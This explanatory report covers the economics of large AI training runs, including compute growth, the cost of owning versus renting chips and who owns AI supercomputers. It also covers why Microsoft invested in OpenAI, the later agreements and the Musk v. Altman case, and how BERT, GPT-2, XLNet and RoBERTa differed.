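Growth in training compute later picked up, though not to the old rate. The largest training run in Epoch AI's figures for 2019 is AlphaStar's, at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 4,500 times as much, or a little over fourfold growth a year. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant a million-fold increase over the same period. Jerome Pesenti of Facebook was right in 2019 that growth of ten times a year could not continue.

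Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They estimated that the final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million, on hardware that had cost about $800 million to acquire.

### Owning and renting

Cottier and colleagues' method for working out what a run costs an owner also produces the $80,000 for RoBERTa. They take the price of a chip, add its share of the servers and network, and reduce the total for age. A chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year because better ones come on sale. They then charge the run for the value lost while it was using the chips:

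hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32

(The multiplier is 0.32 and not 0.28 because the loss is continuous and applies to a shrinking value.)

A V100 GPU cost $11,458 in May 2018. Servers and networking bring that to about $24,000 per GPU, and nearly a year of ageing reduces it to about $18,000. Using 1,024 GPUs for five days comes to 14 chip-years. At a depreciation rate of 0.32 per year, the hardware cost of the run is about $80,000 ($18,000 × 14 × 0.32). Electricity would add several thousand dollars.

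Cottier and colleagues found that, for the models they studied, training on chips rented at a cloud provider's hourly price cost about twice as much, on average, as training on the same chips if owned. For OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022 to reproduce GPT-3, they estimate $0.7 million on owned hardware and $1.5 million on rented hardware.

Both estimates are rough. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of almost $2 million, which is higher than either. Cottier and colleagues judge that the owner's real cost of a run on GPUs is likely to be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. The two-to-one ratio is more reliable than either amount, because both methods multiply a price by the same number of chip-hours, so an error in that number changes both amounts by the same proportion.

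But the ratio overstates the advantage of owning, because it leaves out the data centre building, its operating staff and the interest on any loan, all of which a cloud provider has to recover through its prices. The method also charges a run only for the hours it used. Owning paid off for companies that could keep their chips busy, but if the chips stood idle half the time, the owner's cost per useful hour doubled and the advantage disappeared.

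Google and Facebook could do that because their products needed the same kind of computing. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural-network computing went into running finished models for users, and that companies could move some of the chips doing this work to training. User demand varies during the day, so a company with enough machines for the busiest hour has spare ones at night. Chips that become too slow for the largest training runs can still serve users for years.

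Companies could not use all their data-centre hardware for large training runs. Google's first TPU was unsuitable for training, and chips spread across a data centre are little use for a large run without fast links between them. Spare capacity was probably most useful to researchers for the many small experiments that come before a large run.

Google also saved money by designing its own chips, called TPUs. It does not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to infer their cost. They estimated that the third version, which DeepMind used for AlphaStar, cost about $2,600 to manufacture, and that a GPU of the same speed would have sold for about $10,700. They chose a value between the two, roughly $5,000, which is less than half the $11,458 price of a V100, a GPU that was about as fast.

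This comparison is weak evidence for the size of the saving. The high estimate is based on GPU prices, so almost all of the saving is the profit margin that Google is assumed to have avoided paying Nvidia. The low estimate leaves out the cost of designing the chip. Cottier and colleagues think the true cost of buying a TPU system could be anywhere from a fifth of their estimate to four times their estimate. Google would have saved nothing if the cost were at the top of that range. Their central estimate puts the wear on the TPUs in AlphaStar's final run at only about $100,000.

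Saving electricity mattered much less. Cottier and colleagues assume that the largest companies' data centres used about 12% less power than others for the same work, because they wasted less on cooling. But energy averaged only 9% of hardware and energy costs, so this saved about 1% of the total.

### The engineers

A company also needed people who could make a thousand chips work on one model. In the usual method, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of examples. The chips then exchange their results, average them, and all make the same adjustment to their copies before starting the next batch. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and the exchange takes time. This is why network equipment accounts for about a fifth of the cost of a large group of chips.

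Batch size limits how many chips a training run can use. Google trained BERT with batches of 256 sequences. If Facebook had done the same with RoBERTa, three quarters of its 1,024 GPUs would have been idle. A larger batch can use more GPUs, but the model is then adjusted fewer times for the same amount of text, which might make it worse.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, keeping the total computation fixed. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 84.7% when trained for a million steps with batches of 256, and 84.6% when trained for 31,000 steps with batches of about 8,000. To get the second result, they had to raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, tenfold. They also found training sensitive to a minor setting in the algorithm that makes the adjustments.

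OpenAI traced much of the growth in training compute to discoveries that let researchers train on more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it studied used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the largest used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns. Much larger batches then helped remove that limit.

Microsoft had one of the world's largest clouds in 2019 but still had trouble reproducing BERT from the published methods. Owning data centres helped a lab most when its engineers had already adapted them to large training runs.

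### Was a cloud business necessary?

Facebook ran data centres for its own social networks and rented none of that computing out. It trained RoBERTa on DGX-1 servers, which Nvidia sold to anyone who could afford them. Facebook had no equivalent of Google's TPU, so it paid Nvidia's margin, though presumably with a discount for buying in bulk.

Outside customers of a cloud business helped pay for its data centres and engineers, and used machines that would otherwise have stood idle. Facebook got much the same benefits from its own products. Even the TPU began as a chip for Google's own services.

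Owning a cloud also did not guarantee large training runs. Amazon was the largest cloud provider, but its largest 2019 run with an Epoch AI estimate used 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 2% of RoBERTa's total. Amazon had the machines, but either did not want to train models of that size or did not have a team ready to do it.

OpenAI carried out the second-largest run in the table without owning any data centres, so renting was possible at the scale of 2019, at perhaps twice the cost of owning. The extra cost was tolerable for a run of a few million dollars, but it would matter far more if runs kept growing several-fold a year. A lab that rented would also depend on a provider having enough suitable machines.

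### Who owned the largest machines?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best public data on who owns AI supercomputers. It defines an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one site with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The dataset covers about 500 that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, along with some older ones.

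| Share of total performance | Start of 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by companies | under 40% | about 80% |
| Owned by governments and universities | about 60% | about 15% |
| In the United States | about 70% | about 75% |
| In China | about 20% | about 15% |

The leading supercomputer at the start of 2019 was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 27,648 V100s, 27 times as many as Facebook used for RoBERTa. At 30% utilisation, Summit could in theory have matched the computing used to train AlphaStar in about 30 hours. But the government had built it for many kinds of science, and none of the training runs in the 2019 table came from a government laboratory. Access to chips was therefore not the only reason the companies were ahead.

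Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so these shares are approximate. Companies announce their machines less often than governments do, so their real share was probably higher, especially in 2019. Google's TPUs are especially underrepresented. Nvidia's V100s make up more than 90% of the dataset's performance between 2019 and 2021, which can't be right if Google's fleet was anywhere near as large as its published work suggests. Still, the shift towards companies is too large for missing data to explain easily.

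The figures for China are harder to interpret. Its share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real. Companies can also rent computing power from abroad, so a machine's location does not show who uses it.

More recent evidence suggests that the United States has a large lead in the biggest data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in models was narrower. By 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers in China had made about a quarter of the known models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used for AlphaStar.

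Owning chips and developing leading models have also remained partly separate activities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### Objections to expensive research

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the electricity use and carbon emissions of training language models. Their most quoted figure was for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of network designs. They calculated that one such search had emitted nearly as much carbon dioxide as five American cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

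That figure was far too high. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, a group led from Google, calculated that the real emissions were about 88 times lower. The search had tested designs on a much smaller model than Strubell and colleagues assumed, and had run on efficient hardware in an efficient data centre. Strubell and colleagues had to guess at details that Google had not published, so the mistake was partly a result of the secrecy they were complaining about.

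"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" also raised concerns about the gap in computing between companies and universities, which did not depend on its carbon estimate. It proposed publicly funded shared computing centres. OpenAI, which stood to benefit from large training runs, also suggested that governments increase funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming so expensive.

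In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made a broader criticism of what they called "Red AI", research that improves results by using more computing. They argued that each further improvement of the same size takes many times more computing. They wanted researchers to report the number of operations as well as the accuracy, so that a method that needed less computing could count as progress even if it did not set a record.

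RoBERTa scored 89.3% on the sentence test after 100,000 training steps on the full collection of text, and 90.2% after 500,000 steps, so five times as much computing raised the score by less than one percentage point. But Liu and colleagues found that the model was still improving when they stopped training, and even a small gain was useful to Facebook, which used the model to screen posts.

Important ideas could still come from small experiments. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind every language model in the table of 2019 runs. They trained it on eight GPUs, with less than a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI lists for RoBERTa. A university could have afforded that experiment, but it would have needed a much larger budget to learn how much the design improved with a thousand times more compute.

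## Why did Microsoft invest $1 billion in OpenAI?

In August 2017 Microsoft refused to supply the computers that OpenAI wanted for its Dota 2 project because they would have cost too much. Less than two years later it invested $1 billion in the lab, mainly because its view of Google had changed. Microsoft's engineers had needed about six months to reproduce one Google language model, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had concluded that Microsoft was years behind.

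Most of the evidence comes from two lawsuits. Scott's email came out in an antitrust case against Google. Most of the other internal messages are exhibits from Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of those documents and cautioned that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. His lawyers had more use for messages about money and control than for ones about technology, so the exhibits probably make Microsoft's motives look more commercial than they were.

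### Amazon, Azure and Google

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it listed Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), among its donors. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to his team to ask whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. Microsoft was then trying to catch up with AWS through Azure, its own five-year-old cloud business.

According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. That contract was due for renewal in September. Sam Altman, who was running OpenAI with Musk, instead negotiated a donation from Microsoft of $50 million of computing over three years. He told Musk that Amazon had been difficult about the terms, especially how much OpenAI would have to do for Amazon's marketing, and that its service was not very good technically anyway. In November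 2016, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Azure would be OpenAI's main cloud.

Microsoft wanted publicity from this first deal. Its staff expected OpenAI to create a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service and to attract developers and start-ups that did not use Microsoft's cloud.

In June 2017 Musk called Nadella and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, to train programs that could beat the best human players at Dota 2. Altman followed up in August with a formal pitch. Jason Zander, a senior Azure executive, told Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter". Zander liked the publicity and thought a project of that size would force Azure to improve its machines, but he was not willing to "take a complete bath" for it.

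The public version of Zander's email omits the figures. In 2018, a V100 GPU cost about $24,000, including its share of the server and network. By a rough estimate, the hardware would have cost $240 million even with only one GPU per server, nearly five times Microsoft's whole donation.

OpenAI took the project to Google's cloud, so it trained its best-known program of the period on a rival's machines. It used far fewer GPUs than it had asked for, and Epoch AI puts the number at 1,536 for the largest run.

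By January 2018, Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive who dealt with OpenAI, was telling Altman that he could find hardly anyone there to sponsor a larger deal. Altman began looking for alternatives. Tanzer warned Nadella and others that OpenAI's people had been visiting Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

His colleagues were not very alarmed. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", a supplier it could swap for any other. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had proposed joint work on AI that would extend people's abilities, but sensed little interest. He suspected that the lab was beating people at games partly to support Musk's warnings about the power of AI.

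In early 2018, Scott worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and criticise Azure on the way out, but this fear was too weak to make Microsoft pay what OpenAI was asking. The lab was quickly gaining credibility among researchers, and he would have liked its goodwill, but he was not sure that this alone was worth the price.

### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI was a charity, so it had to file public tax returns. The figures below come from the copies in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* and Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

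| $ million | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts received | 13.8 | 33.2 | 49.9 |
| Total expenses | 11.2 | 28.7 | 51.5 |
| Pay and benefits | at least 6.7 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Everything else | at most 4.6 | 12.9 | 36.1 |

OpenAI's spending on staff was flat in 2018, and all of the growth in its expenses came from other costs, mainly computing. It spent $30.6 million on cloud computing that year, or 59% of its expenses. In 2017 it had spent $12.9 million on everything except pay, so its cloud bill at least doubled in a year. DeepMind, which used Google's machines and spent most of its money on staff, cost more than ten times as much to run as OpenAI in 2018.

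OpenAI's backers had promised $1 billion in 2015, but the lab received only $96.9 million in its first three years. Its income for 2018 included $20 million that had been pledged in 2017 and arrived late. Without that money, its 2018 income would have been about $30 million, slightly less than its cloud bill alone. OpenAI ended the year with $18.9 million in cash, enough for a little over four months at that year's rate of spending.

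Musk had also left the board in February 2018. Estimates of his donations range from $38 million to $44 million, according to GeekWire's trial coverage. If all of that had arrived by the end of 2018, it was around two-fifths of what OpenAI had raised by then.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). At the 2018 rate of donations, it would have taken 20 years to raise even $1 billion. That was far more than a training run cost at the time, but OpenAI was planning for much larger runs. If training compute kept growing elevenfold a year, as in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and computing became no cheaper, a $1 million run would be followed three years later by one that cost $1.3 billion.

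Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, noted that United Way, which calls itself the world's largest privately funded nonprofit, raises $4.6 billion a year. United Way has many donors and a long history, whereas OpenAI was seeking money on that scale for speculative research, and its donors could expect no financial return even if the research became very profitable.

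Hiring was a smaller part of the problem. The researcher John Schulman, the best-paid employee on OpenAI's 2018 tax return, received $549,007, barely half what DeepMind's best-known researchers could ask for. Start-ups usually compete with larger employers by offering staff shares, which a nonprofit cannot do.

### The capped-profit company

To solve this problem, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff there. Investors and employees became limited partners, who share in the profits but do not run the business. The original nonprofit controlled the company as its general partner.

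OpenAI added several safeguards. Everyone who bought or received a stake had to sign an agreement that the lab's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote when the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. An investor who put in $10 million in the first round could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits eventually came to $4 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $3 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing from that stake if the share was $1 billion or less.

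A cap this high affects only extraordinary successes. An investment has to grow by 58% a year to reach 100 times its original value in ten years, or by 26% a year to reach it in 20. OpenAI argued that AGI would be such a success, and would create "orders of magnitude" more value than the company owed its investors.

On 14 July 2019, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, emailed Nadella and Scott that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The companies did not announce the multiple Microsoft had agreed to. At 100 times its investment, the cap would have been $100 billion.

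Hood and OpenAI disagreed less than they seem to. If OpenAI became merely a very profitable company, the cap would not reduce investors' returns, and the structure would work much like an ordinary partnership. The nonprofit's financial claim mattered only if the lab succeeded on the scale it hoped for. Until then, the board's control of the company protected the nonprofit.

Scott had raised a different doubt in March 2018, when he first heard that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. He wondered whether the large donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project to gather researchers who would then build a closed, for-profit business on it. Musk's lawyers made much the same argument eight years later.

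### Kevin Scott's email

On the morning of 12 June 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. Scott's email and Nadella's reply were published as Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*. They fill four pages, and most of the text is blacked out.

Scott admitted that he had been mistaken to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to produce the most impressive game-playing program. The labs had since used the same infrastructure to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. When he looked into the gap between Microsoft and Google in training models, he became "very, very worried".

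His main example was BERT-large, the 340-million-parameter version of Google's BERT. Microsoft knew what to build because Google had published the design, but training its own version took about six months because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models before Microsoft caught up.

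Most of that half-year must have gone into engineering rather than the final training run, since Facebook trained the slightly larger RoBERTa in about five days.

Scott could already see the effects in Google's products. Models like BERT had just raised Google's score by ten percentage points on a measure Microsoft used to compare how well it and its competitors answered search questions. Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good". Microsoft had very capable people working on its Bing search engine, on vision and on speech, he wrote, but the core deep-learning group within each team was very small and was used to modest projects. Even with more resources, they would need time to learn to work at a larger scale. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale", meaning its ability to run machine learning on very large systems.

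Nadella replied that evening and copied in Hood. He called it a "very good email" that explained why he wanted to do the deal and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure teams delivered.

This exchange is better evidence of motive than anything the companies announced, because Scott was writing privately, before the decision, to people who could influence it. But he was also arguing for a large expense, so he had a reason to make the gap sound wide. The BERT example supports a delay of about a year on one model. "Multiple years" was his own judgement of Microsoft's wider position.

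The email also became public through litigation, and its exhibit number, DX0680, follows the usual form for a defendant's exhibit, so Google probably introduced it. If Microsoft had neglected AI, that would help explain Bing's weakness without blaming Google's conduct. Google's interest in that explanation may have affected which emails it chose, but could not have affected what Scott wrote in 2019.

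The visible text has much about Google's lead but little about why funding OpenAI would reduce it. Nadella's comment about infrastructure gives part of the reason. OpenAI would be a demanding user, and Azure's engineers would have to learn to build what it needed. Zander had seen the same benefit in 2017, when he called the scale of the Dota project "a good forcing function", but he did not think then that it justified the cost.

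Gates instead wanted Microsoft to "just do our own", according to Nadella's later testimony. This was reasonable, since Microsoft had a large research division and its own data centres, and the same $1 billion could have paid for bigger teams and machines that it would control completely. But if its existing teams were as small and as cautious as Scott believed, Microsoft would have spent the next few years building a group like the one OpenAI already had.

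### The terms

OpenAI and Microsoft announced the deal on 22 July 2019. They disclosed the $1 billion investment, Azure's role as exclusive cloud provider, a plan to build new supercomputers together, and Microsoft's position as preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. According to the court documents, Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion and approval rights over what the agreement called "Major Decisions".

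Those decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, which implies that the other partners together had put in about $180 million. This share gave Microsoft an effective veto, but it had no seat on the board and could not choose OpenAI's managers or direct its research.

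Altman told the October conference that the investment was cash, not credits for computing on Azure. The difference mattered less to Microsoft because OpenAI had agreed to run its projects exclusively on Azure. If OpenAI kept spending about 59% of its budget on cloud computing, roughly $590 million of the $1 billion would return to Microsoft as sales. Microsoft would still have to provide the machines and electricity, but its cost would be well below the rental price.

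### Google, cloud sales or the research?

The documents support three explanations for the investment. Microsoft may have wanted to catch up with Google, to secure a cloud customer, or to back OpenAI's approach to AI.

Worry about Google is the easiest explanation to support, because it accounts for the timing. In January 2018 the same executives had known about OpenAI's ambitions, its growing reputation and its talks with Amazon, and had not wanted to pay. By June 2019 Microsoft had struggled with BERT and seen Google's search results improve. In his reply, Nadella tied the investment directly to Scott's account of those events. But worry about Google would equally have justified Gates's plan to do the work in-house, so it does not explain why Microsoft chose OpenAI.

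Cloud sales clearly mattered to Hood. She argued in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would gain far more from Azure revenue than from its capped return on the investment. The exclusivity clause fits this argument, as does Microsoft's interest since 2015 in winning OpenAI's cloud business from Amazon. But cloud sales do not easily explain the whole deal. OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2018 was $30.6 million, and Microsoft would not profit merely by getting back part of its own $1 billion as Azure spending. The investment would pay off as a cloud deal only if OpenAI later grew large with money from other sources. Hood's argument therefore depended on a favourable view of OpenAI's prospects, which Microsoft had not held 18 months earlier.

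Nadella testified in his deposition that he and Scott decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. He said this after ChatGPT had made the investment look like an excellent decision, and while defending Microsoft against a claim that it had helped misappropriate a charity's assets. The public statements from 2019 only weakly support his account. OpenAI listed writing text as the latest in a series of advances that also included board games, image generation and robotics, and Microsoft's press release did not single out language.

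Scott's email is better evidence for Nadella's version, because language models had changed Scott's mind about the labs. It shows that by June 2019 he thought these models were commercially important and hard to build. It is less clear that he or Nadella already thought OpenAI had a better method than Google, whose model had caused the alarm. Of the leading labs Scott named, OpenAI was also the only one Microsoft could invest in, because Google owned the other two.

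Microsoft most likely invested because it feared competition from Google, and chose OpenAI because the lab already had people who could train large models and needed a cloud partner. The prospect of Azure revenue made the price easier to accept. Microsoft's executives didn't need to believe that OpenAI was close to AGI to invest for these reasons.

### From $1 billion to $13 billion

Microsoft acquired an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's next large language model, in September 2020. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until January 2023. Altman had told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money". This was a change from 2019, when OpenAI said that building a product would distract it from its work.

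In 2022 Altman told staff that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, according to the deposition of Mira Murati, then a vice president at the lab. ChatGPT came out that November, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total to about $13 billion.

By then Microsoft's main worry was dependence on OpenAI. In April 2022 Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft had ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the decision was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to make do with less, which Gates's plan would have avoided.

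*Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that planning documents from early 2023 set out a return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. That is about seven times the investment, far below the multiple of 100 that OpenAI had offered its first backers. Under a footnote, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling every four years, which would protect the nonprofit much less than a fixed cap. Nadella pointed out that the return could also have been zero.

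In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power under the 2019 structure to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Microsoft learned of this 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, and its veto did not cover the decision. Over the weekend it prepared a new subsidiary and offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Many employees were threatening to leave. The board took Altman back within five days, after he had discussed possible new directors with Nadella and Scott, who objected to some of them. The board had legal control, but this was little use against combined pressure from the staff and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers.

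### The 2025 and 2026 agreements

Microsoft's veto became valuable when OpenAI decided to abandon the capped-profit structure. OpenAI announced the plan in December 2024, and a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025. The change needed Microsoft's consent because it was a "Major Decision".

The two companies completed the deal on 28 October 2025. It gave Microsoft 27% of the new company and removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. At investors' $500 billion valuation of OpenAI, that stake was worth $135 billion, about ten times what Microsoft had invested. The nonprofit kept a minority stake but lost its right to all profits above the investors' caps. That right would have been worth the most if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped.

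In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud contracts, but OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS, the cloud provider it had left in 2016.

A further agreement in April 2026 ended the remaining exclusivity. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, according to its *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. Azure is still its main provider and normally gets new products first. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but other companies can also license them. OpenAI also continues to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The Information, a technology news site, put that total at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue.

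Hood was right that the business with OpenAI could become enormous. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with the lab in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the following three months it took in $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That quarter's income from OpenAI was ten times the original investment. These figures are revenue, not profit, and Microsoft does not publish the cost of providing the computing. Hood's comparison with the capped return no longer applies because Microsoft negotiated the cap away.

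### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI had broken the terms of his donations and that Microsoft had aided them. He sought more than $100 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk had agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, and that the talks had failed because he wanted full control. Nadella told Microsoft's lawyer that Musk had not contacted him to object in 2019, 2020 or 2023. He acknowledged to Musk's lawyer that he did not know of any full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026.

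On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. It found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The nine jurors' unanimous verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case (WMOT, 2026). The claims against Microsoft failed because they too were late (AFP, *Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*, 2026).

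The court therefore never decided Scott's 2018 question of whether OpenAI could properly build a profit-making company on a charity's work. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The May defeat was still the latest result in the case in late November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Reuters. Two of Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas, accusing it of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the AI chatbot market. Apple settled in September, and a jury is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027.

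## What did Google, Facebook and OpenAI build in 2019?

Google, Facebook and OpenAI all built language models and game-playing programs in 2019. The largest training runs of the year were for game-playing programs, but the language models proved more important.

### Filling in words and predicting the next one

Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 both use the Transformer design, but the two labs trained them to do different things. A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers. At every layer, it updates that list using a weighted average of the lists for other words in the passage, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a passage about rivers than in one about loans.

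In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to fill in gaps in text. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model had to predict each one from the words on both sides. Usually they replaced the chosen token with a blank marker. But the model also had to work on real text, which has no blank markers, so they used a random token a tenth of the time and left the original in place another tenth. They also gave the model two stretches of text and trained it to judge whether the second had followed the first in the source.

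The researchers then adapted BERT to each task, a step called fine-tuning, which took at most an hour on a single Google cloud TPU. They also released the code and the trained models for free, so other labs could skip the expensive initial training.

Google made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT, which OpenAI had published earlier in 2018, to compare the two. The networks were nearly identical, except that GPT could use only the words to the left of the one it was predicting. The smaller BERT averaged 79.6 on eight language tests and GPT averaged 75.1. BERT had also trained on more text, so its use of context on both sides may not explain the whole gap.

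OpenAI kept predicting from left to right. GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019, treats the probability of a passage as a product:

p(passage) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Training raises this product for real text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that a large enough model would pick up other skills while learning to predict text. For example, web pages sometimes give a French phrase followed by its English translation, and a model that can translate will predict the English better. They collected eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points from other users.

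They then tested GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. They got summaries by adding "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after an article and letting the model continue. On a test of answering questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2's results on such tasks were far below those of the best specialised systems. Even on familiar subjects, GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

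Larger versions of GPT-2 performed better. Radford and colleagues trained four versions and tested how often each could predict the last word of a passage when doing so required long context. The smallest, with 117 million parameters, got 46% right. The next two got 55% and 60%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, got 63%. The largest was still improving when they stopped training it, and OpenAI expected further gains from more computing and data.

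### What XLNet, RoBERTa and T5 changed

BERT predicts hidden words independently of one another. In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) show why this is a problem using the sentence "New York is a city", with "New" and "York" hidden. If half of such sentences in the training text were about New York and half about Los Angeles, BERT would learn to give "New" a 50% chance in the first gap and "York" a 50% chance in the second, which makes "New Angeles" as likely as "New York".

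XLNet, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Google published in June 2019, predicts words one at a time, as GPT-2 does, but in a random order. The two models therefore try to maximise different quantities:

BERT: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

XLNet: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

The order in which XLNet predicts words changes from one training example to the next, but the words keep their places in the sentence. Over many examples, XLNet learns to use context from both sides of a word. With the same text and training settings as BERT, it scored higher on all 11 tests that Yang and colleagues tried.

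A month later, Facebook's RoBERTa cast doubt on how much of this progress required a new method. Liu and colleagues kept BERT's network and its gap-filling exercise. They dropped the exercise on pairs of passages, since it turned out not to help, and hid different words each time a passage was repeated. Mostly they trained for longer on more text. The table gives scores on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The number of sequences processed is the batch size multiplied by the number of training steps.

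| Model | Training text | Sequences processed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 13 GB | 256 million | 86.6 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 256 million | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 820 million | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 820 million | 89.3 |
| XLNet | 126 GB | 1.0 billion | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.2 |

XLNet beat BERT by 1.8 points when both had the same training, but BERT's method scored higher than XLNet when given about three times as much training on similar text. Yang and colleagues later retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, and it scored 90.8. XLNet's design therefore added 0.6 points on this test, while Facebook's changes to BERT's training had added 3.6. XLNet had a larger advantage, about two points, on a reading exam with longer passages.

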